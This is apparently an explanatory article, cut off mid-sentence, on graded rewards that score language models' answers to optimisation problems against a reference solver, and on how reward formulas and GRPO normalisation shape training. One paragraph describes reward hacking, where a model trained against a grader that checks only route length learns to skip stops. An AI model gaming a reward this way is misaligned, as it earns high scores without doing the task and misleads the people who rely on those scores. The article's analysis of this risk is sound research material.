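# Rewards that grade solution quality against a reference solver in the training of language models

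## Training language models on problems that have better and worse answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most work on reasoning uses a pass-or-fail score, based on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. Such a score is poorly suited to tasks like planning a delivery round or packing a container, which have many acceptable answers, some far better than others. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on these tasks by running a conventional optimisation program on each problem and rewarding the model according to how close its answer comes to the program's result.

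### One delivery round and three answers

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem: given some places and the distances between them, find the shortest round trip that visits each place once. Take a van that leaves a depot A and has five stops to make, in a town with a square street grid. Counting in blocks east and north of the depot, A is at (0, 0), B at (9, 0), C at (10, 0), D at (10, 5), E at (1, 5) and F at (0, 5). All six places lie on the edge of a rectangle ten blocks by five, so one lap of the edge takes in every stop in 30 blocks. No round trip can be shorter, since the van has to cross the town from west to east and back, and from south to north and back. Suppose a language model, asked three times for a route, gives these answers:

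| Answer | Route | Length in blocks | Visits every stop? | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A-B-C-D-F-A | 30 | No, misses E | 0 |
| Zigzag | A-D-F-C-E-B-A | 76 | Yes | 1 |
| Near-optimal | A-C-B-D-E-F-A | 32 | Yes | 1 |

A *feasible answer* satisfies every hard constraint of the problem, whatever its quality. Here that means visiting each stop once and returning to the depot. The *objective value* is the number to be minimised or maximised, here the length of the route. The *optimum* is the best objective value of any feasible answer, here 30 blocks. The near-optimal route overshoots B and doubles back one block, which makes it 2 blocks longer than the optimum, an *optimality gap* of about 7%. The zigzag route has a gap of 153%.

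A *binary reward*, which has only two levels, gives both of these routes the same mark if it rewards either feasibility or only the exact optimum, since both routes are feasible and neither is optimal. A cut-off in between, say 10% above the optimum, would separate them, but it would not distinguish between routes on the same side of it, and whoever sets it has to know roughly where the optimum lies. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 20-stop delivery route that is valid but three times longer than necessary, which it calls "functionally useless". It proposes a *graded reward*, which rises with the quality of a feasible answer.

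The incomplete route is 30 blocks long, the same as the best possible tour, because E lies on the way from D to F and the van drives past it without stopping. Ranking by length alone would put this route first, so any grader of solution quality has to check feasibility before it scores the objective value.

### Why checking is cheap and finding the best answer is not

A few lines of code can check a route by confirming that it visits every stop exactly once and adding up the legs, so the work grows in proportion to the number of stops. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, observe that for hard optimisation problems a computer can typically test feasibility and compute the objective value quickly, even where finding the optimum is impractical. This makes these problems attractive for training, which requires scoring a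 very large number of attempts faster than people could.

Finding the best route becomes much harder as places are added. Six places allow only 60 different round trips, so a computer can try them all. For twenty places, Li and colleagues give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ distinct round trips if starting point and direction are ignored. Exact solvers rule out whole families of routes at once instead of checking each one. This often works very well, but it isn't guaranteed to. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed maps on which the solving time of Concorde, an exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, grows exponentially.

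Problems with this kind of difficulty are called *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time exact method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. The travelling salesman problem and many packing and scheduling problems are NP-hard. Whether any NP-hard problem has such a method is the P versus NP question, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted as unsolved in November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, under which the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Fortnow explains in *The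 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

A program can instantly confirm that a route is feasible and 32 blocks long, but this check does not show whether a 30-block route was possible. On this map we can tell from the rectangle, but most maps have no such easy test. To grade quality on an absolute scale, the trainer therefore needs a reference value from another source.

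Trainers usually compare the model's answer with that of a *heuristic*, a fast method that tends to find good solutions but does not guarantee the best one. A simple heuristic for routing is to always drive to the nearest unvisited stop. Starting from A, it produces the route A-F-E-D-C-B-A, which is 30 blocks long and optimal. Starting from C, it goes first to B, one block away, and produces the 32-block route in the table. A *reference solver* is the heuristic or exact program that the trainer uses for this comparison, and the *reference value* is the objective value that the program reached on the same problem.

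### How the training works

The name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The established practice was to score a model's responses with a reward model, a separate neural network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers and instructions where a program can check whether the response complies. In general, RLVR means training a model on its own sampled answers, scored by a program instead of by people or a learned judge. The score does not have to be binary, although in practice it mostly has been.

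The most common training algorithm in this setting is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the "workhorse" of the field. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round begins with a prompt, such as the street map above and a request for a short route. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that the answers differ. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question; Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as common choices. A scoring program then assigns each answer a reward. (*DeepSeekMath* itself still used a learned reward model at this point. The algorithm works with either.)

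Next, GRPO turns the rewards R₁ to R_G of the G answers into *advantages*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The advantage measures how far an answer's reward is above or below the group average. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, compares an answer with the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computing time that the second network would take.

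Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. When the reward comes only at the end, as it does for a finished route, all tokens in an answer share the same advantage. A sensible first half of a bad route is therefore penalized as much as the later mistake that spoiled it, and this error averages out only over many samples. A clipping rule keeps one batch of answers from moving the probabilities too far.

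The final ingredient is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift by comparing how the two models spread their probability over possible next tokens, and a coefficient sets the penalty's weight (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). *Tulu 3* offers some evidence that the penalty guards against a loss of general ability. With lower coefficients, the model moved further from where it began and its average score across a broad set of benchmarks usually fell, even though training still raised the reward on the target task. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), two later recipes for training reasoning models, omit the penalty to give the model more room to explore.

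A feasibility reward gives the three routes 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The formula then gives the incomplete route an advantage of −1.41 and the zigzag and near-optimal routes +0.71 each. Training on this group teaches the model to visit every stop, but it reinforces the 76-block route as strongly as the 32-block one.

Once the model has learned to visit every stop, a binary reward no longer provides a training signal, because when every answer in a group scores 1, each reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. Implementations such as *AgentMath* add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Bay and Yearick call groups with no nonzero advantages silent. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each try, they put the chance that a group of G answers is silent at p^G + (1 − p)^G, so a model that gives feasible answers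 95% of the time learns nothing from about two-thirds of its groups of eight. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent there too. Eight correct answers to a mathematics problem leave little more to learn about correctness, but eight feasible routes may include one of 32 blocks and one of 76, and a binary reward gives both the same score.

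Any reward, binary or graded, is open to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A grader that added up the legs of the incomplete route but didn't count the stops would give it full marks, and training would then favour routes that leave out as many stops as possible. The model need not intend this, because the update reinforces whatever scored well. Concern about reward hacking is one reason for using programs as graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that did much to popularise GRPO, describes two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. It reports avoiding neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. A rule-based grader removes that weakness, but it can still reward bad answers if its rules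 are wrong or incomplete.

### From routing networks to language models

Researchers used route length as a reward well before they tried it on language models. Irwan Bello and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to produce a tour from the coordinates of a set of cities and rewarded it for short tours. Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling (2019), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, did the same with a newer architecture and extended the approach to other routing problems. Neither method needed a solver's answers for training. Bello and colleagues compared each tour's length with a second network's prediction, while Kool and colleagues compared it with the length of the tour that the best earlier copy of their network produced on the same map. These specialised networks could not read a problem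 stated in words, and what they learned about tours had no obvious bearing on anything else.

Researchers tested language models on problems with better and worse answers before training models on them. NPHardEval, a 2024 benchmark with nine tasks, and NPPC, a 2025 benchmark with 25, measured how well existing models solve NP-hard and related problems. Li and colleagues write in *Forge* that both benchmarks mainly check whether an answer is valid or use coarse measures of quality, and that neither supplies the near-optimal values that a graded reward would need. This description may be a little ungenerous, since the team has a competing benchmark. The missing values are still the important point because, unlike a test of validity, a reward for closeness to the optimum requires them.

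From 2025, researchers began using reference solvers to grade answers during training. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of ten NP-hard tasks with a program that generates problems, a program that checks answers, and a heuristic whose result serves as the reference value in the reward. For the travelling salesman problem, the heuristic is a stronger version of the nearest-stop rule. It builds tours from several starting points, then improves the result through local changes until no change helps or time runs out. The generators can produce as many new problems as training requires, each with a reference value, without anyone having to solve them by hand. Lin and colleagues (2026) instead dropped the reference and ranked a model's answers to the same problem against one another.

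## Turning an objective value into a reward

The lengths of two routes, say 32 and 76 blocks, don't determine how much more reward the shorter one should get, or where to place a route that skips a stop on the same scale. In *NP-Engine*, Li and colleagues answered both questions with a short formula, which they kept unchanged in *Forge*. Other teams have chosen different formulas, and small differences between them can favour quite different behaviour.

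### The *NP-Engine* formula

The reward is a sum of two terms:

R = R_format + R_feasibility

The format term is +1 if the response has the required layout, with step-by-step reasoning followed by a clearly marked answer, and −1 otherwise. The feasibility term is −1.5 for an infeasible answer. For a feasible one it equals the *quality ratio*, which compares the model's objective value with the reference value:

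- when maximising, model's value / reference value
- when minimising, reference value / model's value

Either way, the ratio rises as the answer improves and equals 1 when it matches the reference. If the reference solver finds the 30-block tour, the three delivery routes score as follows:

| Answer | Format | Feasibility term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (30 blocks, misses E) | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
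| Zigzag (76 blocks) | +1 | 30/76 = 0.39 | 1.39 |
| Near-optimal (32 blocks) | +1 | 30/32 = 0.94 | 1.94 |

The format term matters mostly at the start of training, when a program may be unable to find the answer in the response. Breaking the layout lowers the reward by 2 points, more than the whole range of the quality ratio. Once the model always follows the layout, every reward includes the same +1, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average.

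Both papers give the ratio's range as above 0 and up to 1. The upper limit holds only if the model never beats the reference solver. A heuristic solver can't guarantee that, and the formula doesn't cap the ratio at 1.

Dividing by the reference value puts tour lengths, packed values and numbers of colours on one scale, but the size of the steps on that scale varies by task. One of the ten tasks is to find the largest clique in a graph, where a clique is a set of points (vertices) that are all linked to one another. The largest cliques in the *Forge* benchmark have 4 to 8 vertices, so an answer that is one vertex short scores between 0.75 and 0.875, and the next possible score is full marks. By contrast, a tour of 50 cities can improve by a fraction of a per cent at a time.

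### How the penalty sets the appetite for risk

Another task is graph colouring, where the model colours every vertex so that no two linked vertices share a colour, using as few colours as possible. The hard training problems in *Forge* have 25 to 32 vertices and need 6 to 8 colours. For example, the reference solver might use 8 colours on a graph with 32 vertices.

A model can avoid all risk by giving every vertex its own colour. This trivial answer never breaks the rule, and it has a quality ratio of 8/32 = 0.25. A more ambitious strategy reuses colours. Suppose it produces a valid colouring in 60% of attempts, and that nine in ten of the valid colourings use nine colours while the tenth uses eight. The average quality ratio of the valid ones is then 0.9. In the other 40% of attempts, two linked vertices end up with the same colour. Leaving out the format term, which is the same for both,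 the ambitious strategy earns on average

0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.06

The trivial answer earns 0.25, so the reward favours it. For the ambitious strategy to win, its feasibility rate p has to satisfy 0.9p − 1.5(1 − p) > 0.25, which gives p > 0.73. More generally, if the penalty is P, the ambitious quality q and the cautious quality c, the break-even point is (c + P) / (q + P). Other penalties move it a long way:

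| Penalty for an infeasible answer | Feasibility rate at which ambition pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 5 | 89% |

Li and colleagues score their benchmark as in the first row, counting an infeasible answer as 0. On that measure the ambitious strategy scores much higher, 0.54 against 0.25. The training reward ranks the two strategies in the opposite order, so a model that maximizes it could still have a poor benchmark average.

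A real model isn't choosing between two fixed strategies, and its ambitious attempts may become more reliable with practice. But while their reliability remains below the break-even point, training on average makes them rarer, so the model gets less practice at them. The order of the training problems probably helps. *Forge* starts with easy problems, chosen so that a baseline model already gives feasible answers to 70–90% of them, and moves on to hard ones, where the figure is 10–40%. A model can learn to reuse colours on problems where the attempt usually succeeds.

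How large the penalty should be depends on what happens to the answers. If a route goes straight to a driver, an invalid one may well be worse than a long one. If a program checks each answer first and can ask for another, an invalid answer wastes only some computing time. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) draw eight answers per problem and keep the best feasible one. If the attempts are independent, a strategy that gives a feasible answer 60% of the time will give at least one in eight tries 99.9% of the time. For that use, a penalty of 1.5 looks too high.

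*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses no penalty for infeasible answers. It leaves them out of the training comparisons and runs a repair program on the model's output. For the travelling salesman problem, the program deletes repeated visits and inserts missing stops where they fit best. It would turn the incomplete van route into the optimal tour by inserting E. Without the repair, feasibility on a vehicle-routing task fell from 100% to 85%. The average optimality gap moved only from 3.52% to 3.41%, so the repaired answers were not much worse than the rest.

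However, repair needs a fast way to reach a feasible answer from any starting point. In *Forge*'s subset-sum task, the chosen numbers must add up exactly to a target, and even finding one such subset is NP-hard.

### Partial credit for constraints

The *NP-Engine* formula gives −1.5 both to a route that misses one stop and to a route that misses ten. Jiang and colleagues instead give credit for each constraint an answer satisfies. For the travelling salesman problem, an answer gets 0.2 for the right format, 0.5 for visiting every place exactly once and 0.3 for returning to the start. The weights for each problem add up to 1, and the constraints the model breaks most easily tend to have larger weights. When no answer in a group is feasible, partial credit still distinguishes answers that satisfy most of the constraints from those that satisfy few or none.

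To this they add a quality term:

α / (1 + gap)

The gap is the optimality gap as a fraction, and α, which weights quality against feasibility, is 1 in their experiments. For minimisation, this is equivalent to the quality ratio, because the gap is (model − best) / best, so 1 + gap equals model / best and its inverse is best / model. For maximisation, they use model / best, because a worse answer has a smaller value and best / model would give it a higher reward.

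The equation in the paper makes the quality term 0 only if the response has the wrong format. As written, then, an infeasible answer in the right format still collects it. A later passage in the same paper describes the term as 0 for infeasible solutions. The van shows how much depends on which version a trainer implements:

| Answer | Constraint credit | Quality term | Total as the equation stands | Total if infeasible answers get no quality term |
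|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Zigzag | 1.0 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Near-optimal | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

Taken literally, the equation puts the route that skips a customer above the zigzag route that serves everyone.

The orienteering problem, in which a traveller collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit, is even more exposed. A route that exceeds the limit can collect more than the best legal route, so its quality term can exceed 1. With the paper's weights, an illegal route with 10% more prizes than the legal optimum would get 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, the same as a legal route with 60% of the optimum. Jiang and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, most of their model's infeasible answers overstepped a limit only slightly, in pursuit of a better objective value.

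### Powers and pass thresholds

With the plain quality ratio, going from 0.50 to 0.55 is worth as much as going from 0.90 to 0.95. A trainer who cares mainly about excellent answers can raise the ratio to a power. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, do this in several tasks of RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 programs that each generate problems of one kind and score the answers. They use the fifth power in some tasks and the tenth in others:

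| Ratio | Fifth power | Tenth power | Pass threshold at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

In some of these tasks, the ratio measures something other than solution quality. When the model sorts a list, the ratio is the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power. When the model has to find a path that visits every vertex of a graph once, the ratio is the share of steps that follow an existing edge, raised to the fifth power, so the score measures how close the path is to being feasible. RLVE-Gym has milder penalties than *NP-Engine*. It gives −1 to a response that the program cannot read and, in the path task, −0.5 to a readable list that is not an ordering of all the vertices.

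With the ratio raised to the tenth power, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 0.25 to the reward, five times as much as under the plain ratio, while an improvement from 0.50 to 0.55 adds less than 0.002. This rewards a strong model well for gaining the last few per cent. A weak model whose feasible answers all score around 0.5 gets almost the same reward for each of them, and if the group also contains an infeasible answer with a reward of −0.5, the gap between feasible and infeasible answers is far larger than any gap among the feasible ones.

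Raising the ratio to a power also encourages risk, whereas the penalty discourages it. Suppose one strategy always reaches a ratio of 0.8, while another has an even chance of reaching 1.0 or 0.5. With the plain ratio as the reward, the steady strategy scores 0.80 and the gamble averages 0.75. With the fifth power, the steady strategy scores 0.33 and the gamble averages 0.52. Favoring the gamble suits a system that draws several answers and keeps the best, but not one that must use its first answer.

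As the exponent grows, the reward for any solution worse than the reference approaches 0. The extreme case is a pass threshold, a binary reward based on solution quality. When the objective is a small whole number, a threshold can be stricter than it looks. The largest cliques in the *Forge* benchmark have at most 8 vertices, so a clique smaller than the maximum has a ratio of at most 7/8, and a threshold of 0.9 would accept only the optimum.

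Studies that use graded rewards also use thresholds for other purposes. For a comparison with ordinary supervised training, Li and colleagues collected 10,000 worked solutions from a larger model, keeping only those with a quality ratio above 0.5. Zeng and colleagues make a task harder once the model gets 90% of the answers right at the current top level, which requires a cut-off on the graded scale for what counts as right.

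### Where the scale has its zero

All of these formulas assume that the quality ratio measures quality consistently. This holds only if an objective value of 0 is a sensible bottom of the scale, which is not the case for many problems.

The clearest case involves two equivalent problems. The first is to find the smallest *vertex cover*, a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge in a graph. The second is to find the largest *independent set*, a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The vertices left out of a cover always form an independent set, because the cover would have missed any edge between them. If the smallest cover in a graph with 100 vertices has 60, the largest independent set therefore has 40.

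Suppose a model finds a cover of 70 vertices. Its quality ratio is 60/70 = 0.86. The 30 vertices left out form an independent set, and the largest possible one has 40, so the same solution has a ratio of 0.75 on that problem. The gap is widest for the trivial answer of putting all 100 vertices in the cover, which is feasible and scores 0.60, while the matching independent set is empty and scores 0. On a denser 100-vertex graph whose smallest cover has 90 vertices, every cover scores between 0.9 and 1.

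Jiang and colleagues train on both problems, using graphs from the same generator and optimal values from the same exact solver. They score independent sets by the plain ratio and covers by 1 / (1 + gap), so their rewards have this inconsistency.

*Forge* may have a similar problem with its bisection task, in which the model tries to split a graph into two equal halves while cutting as little edge weight as possible. Dividing the reported average ratios by the success rates gives the average quality of feasible answers, which is 0.51 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 0.53 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for OpenAI's much stronger o3. Better splits existed, since DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 0.79. Almost any balanced split probably cuts about twice as much weight as the reference, and so scores about 0.5 even without any optimization.

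Adding a constant to the objective has a similar effect. Suppose the van takes a minute per block and ten minutes to unload at each of its five stops. Unloading adds 50 minutes to every complete route, so it doesn't change which route is best or by how many minutes. But the zigzag route's ratio rises from 30/76 = 0.39 to 80/126 = 0.63.

GRPO hides part of the problem because it cancels any shift or rescaling applied equally to all rewards in a group. It can't do this when the ratio is used alongside a fixed penalty such as −1.5, compared with a fixed pass threshold such as 0.9, or raised to a power.

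To be unaffected by an added constant, a score has to depend on differences between objective values. To be unaffected by a change of units, it has to divide one such difference by another. The best value supplies one fixed point, and a trivial answer that takes no skill can supply the other:

score = (trivial − model) / (trivial − best)

The trivial answer scores 0 and the best scores 1. For the cover, the trivial answer is all 100 vertices, and the score is (100 − 70) / (100 − 60) = 0.75. For the independent set, the trivial answer is the empty set, and the score is (0 − 30) / (0 − 40), which is also 0.75. Turning a minimisation problem into a maximisation problem changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so the score stays the same.

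For the independent set, this is the plain ratio, as it is for other maximisation problems where doing nothing is allowed and worth 0, such as filling a knapsack. The distortion therefore mainly affects minimisation tasks, which make up four of the ten tasks in *Forge*.

One of these is graph colouring, where the repair also changes the earlier risk calculation. Giving all 32 vertices their own colour now scores 0 instead of 0.25, and the ambitious strategy's valid colourings average 0.96. With the penalty still at 1.5, the ambitious strategy has the higher expected reward when more than 61% of its colourings are valid, instead of 73%.

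Both the fault and the repair long predate language models. Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, criticised the custom of judging heuristics by percentage error and set out properties that a proper measure should have. As Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo summarise them in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the measure should get smaller as solutions improve, equal 0 for an optimal solution, and be the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent problems. Percentage error and the plain ratio both lack the last property. Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure*, developed a notion of equivalence that covers added constants, changes of scale and some conversions between minimising and maximising. Their measure, the *differential approximation ratio*, is the formula above with the worst feasible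 value in place of the trivial one.

Gutin and colleagues prefer to measure the share of all feasible solutions that are no better than the one found, a measure that also passes Zemel's tests. In their example, a map with five cities has 12 tours, with lengths from 4 to 14, and a simple method finds one of length 7. Eight of the 12 tours are no better, so it scores 0.67. The differential ratio is (14 − 7) / (14 − 4) = 0.70, and the plain ratio is 4/7 = 0.57. Their measure is rarely practical as a training reward, because it requires knowing how every other feasible solution compares. Gutin and colleagues also acknowledge that the plain ratio is very useful for many heuristics, and that no single number can capture solution quality.

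At least one training suite, RLVE-Gym, already uses the repaired form. In one of its tasks, Zeng and colleagues ask the model for the value of x at which a polynomial is lowest. The plain ratio would make no sense because the lowest value can be negative or zero. Their reward is the formula above raised to the fifth power, with a simple point such as x = 0 as the trivial answer. For x² − 4x, the lowest value is −4, at x = 2, and the value at x = 0 is 0. If the model answers x = 1, the polynomial's value is −3, so the formula gives (0 + 3) / (0 + 4) = 0.75 and the reward is 0.75⁵ = 0.24. Adding 10 to the polynomial would leave the reward unchanged.

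The trainer still has to choose the trivial answer. The worst feasible answer would be the most principled choice, but these polynomials have no highest value, and finding the longest tour through a set of cities is as hard as finding the shortest. The van example has only six places, so the longest route is easy to find. It is the zigzag route, which therefore scores 0, and the near-optimal route scores (76 − 32) / (76 − 30) = 0.96.

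For larger maps, a stand-in that takes little computation is to visit the places in the order the problem lists them. On the van's map that order is optimal, so the formula would divide by zero. When the stand-in is good but not optimal, many answers will be worse than it and score below 0. For x² − 4x, the answer x = 6 scores −3, and raising that to the fifth power gives −243. Zeng and colleagues state that all their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so their program presumably cuts off such values. An even power would be worse, because it would turn the −3 into a large positive reward.

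## How graded rewards change the training update

GRPO turns rewards into advantages relative to the group, so a quality ratio of 0.6 can give an answer a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in another.

### A group with one infeasible answer

Suppose the task is to pack a knapsack with as much value as possible, and the reference value is 100. The model answers four times. Three packings are feasible, worth 60, 80 and 90, and the fourth exceeds the weight limit. All four follow the required layout, so the formula that Li and colleagues use in *Forge* gives each feasible packing 1 plus its quality ratio and the infeasible one 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The four rewards average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The binary reward in the table checks only feasibility.

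| Answer | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Graded reward | Graded advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 60 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Worth 80 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| Worth 90 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| Infeasible | 0 | −1.73 | −0.5 | −1.72 |

The two sets of advantages are nearly the same. With grading, the packing worth 90 has an advantage 0.30 higher than the packing worth 60, but the gap between the packing worth 60 and the infeasible one is 2.13, seven times as large. About 99% of the variance in these rewards comes from the difference between feasible and infeasible answers. As long as infeasible answers are common, a graded reward therefore mostly teaches the model to respect the constraints, as a binary reward does, and it also reinforces mediocre packings.

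Without the infeasible answer, the same three packings would get −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07. Training would then discourage the packing worth 60, and the gap between the best and worst feasible answers would be eight times as wide. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* leaves infeasible answers out of the comparison, which has this effect in every group, but the update then no longer discourages infeasible answers.

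A smaller penalty helps only partly. If the infeasible packing got 0 instead of −1.5 for feasibility, the four advantages would be 0.07, 0.64, 0.93 and −1.65. Quality would count for more, and the packing worth 60 would get almost no reinforcement, but the infeasible answer would still account for 90% of the variance.

Groups in which every answer is feasible are rare until the model is very reliable. With 16 answers per group, a model that gives feasible answers 75% of the time produces such a group for about 1% of problems. If it gives feasible answers 99% of the time, it does so for about 85% of problems.

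### Near-ties count as much as large differences

If four feasible packings are worth 60, 70, 80 and 90, a binary reward scores them all the same and gives no training signal. The graded reward gives them normalized advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the update makes the better packings more likely.

Four packings with ratios of 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 get the same advantages as four whose ratios are spaced a hundred times further apart, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are.

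In larger groups, the relative spacing of the rewards still matters. For the packings worth 60 to 90, raising the ratios to the fifth power changes the advantages to −1.10, −0.63, 0.19 and 1.54, which favours the best one more strongly. The advantages in the near-tied group barely change, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over such a short interval. The choice of reward curve therefore has almost no effect on problems where the model's answers are about equally good.

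When the objective is a small whole number, such as the number of colours in a graph colouring, answers either tie or differ by at least one step. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommendation systems, works out a case with eight answers, where seven tie and one is a single step better. The better answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values as for one success and seven failures, no matter how small the step is. For graph colouring, this may be what the trainer wants, since saving a colour can be difficult and rare.

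Small reward differences are less welcome when they come from something other than quality. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which all answers are right, or all wrong, so a minor reward term such as response length determines the advantages. Training can then reward a wrong answer for being short. *EFRame* uses binary rewards wherever possible for this reason. When all answers are feasible, the quality ratio determines the advantages in the same way, as intended. But if every colouring in a group uses nine colours, the quality ratios are equal, and even a tiny bonus for brevity determines the advantages.

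### Is the magnification harmful?

The usual objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that small reward differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus a random error. When the errors are large compared with the true differences, the division scales them up to the size that real differences would have. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a problem's normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

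A program that adds up the legs of a route makes no such errors, so a tour it scores as 0.1% shorter than another really is shorter. The division multiplies a problem's whole update by a single factor. This changes how much the problem counts relative to others in the batch, but not the ratio of the useful part of its update to the accidental part. With exact grading, the objection is therefore mainly that a problem on which the model could gain 0.3% counts as much as one on which it could gain 30%.

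### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average and stop there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed this under the name Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They were concerned with binary rewards, where the standard deviation is smallest for questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, so the division gives those questions extra weight. With graded rewards, the extra weight goes to any problem on which the answers turn out alike. (Dr. GRPO also drops a second division, by the length of the response, which dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers.)

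Without the division, the packings worth 60 to 90 get advantages between −0.15 and 0.15, while the near-tied ones get between −0.0015 and 0.0015. This suits a trainer who wants the highest average reward, because problems with larger differences in reward then have more influence on the update. Some evidence suggests that omitting the division also works better with graded scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the two versions on open-ended text and found faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division.

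Omitting the division by the standard deviation slows learning on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the size of a problem's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. When nearly all answers fail, the standard deviation is small and its square is much smaller. They simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 problems in groups of eight. The quarter of the problems that were hardest at the start reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation used a single adjustable number for each problem in place of a language model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect in practice. Graded rewards raise a similar concern when the model gets close to the reference value on a problem. Its answers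 then differ less and the updates shrink, which is a problem when the last per cent of solution quality matters.

The scale of the reward also matters again. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* multiplies its undivided advantages by a fixed factor of 6, a setting that standard GRPO doesn't need. With the *Forge* formula, the penalty is a larger problem. The group with one infeasible packing has undivided advantages of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and −1.7, so it would influence the update far more than the all-feasible group, where the largest advantage is 0.15.

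*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses the alternative of dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps advantages small when answers nearly tie, but it has the same weakness. If infeasible answers elsewhere in the batch raise the batch's standard deviation to about 1, the best packing in the all-feasible group gets an advantage of about 0.15, compared with 1.34 when dividing within the group. Dividing within the group therefore lets the model keep learning about quality on some problems while it still fails on others. This makes the case against dividing within the group weaker for *Forge* than the experiments on open-ended text suggest.

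Raising the small constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation may offer a compromise. Setting it to 0.02 would reduce the top advantage from 1.34 to 0.07 in the near-tied group, but only to 1.14 in the group worth 60 to 90. Lin and colleagues avoid the issue by skipping standardisation, since their ranking-based reward has fixed bounds.

### How often a group carries no signal

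However the trainer scales the advantages, a group in which all rewards are equal teaches nothing. Lin and colleagues calculate how often this happens for any reward with separate levels. If an answer has probability p₁ of landing on the first level, p₂ on the second and so on, and the G answers are independent, then all of them land on level z with probability p_z^G. The chance that the whole group ties is the sum over levels:

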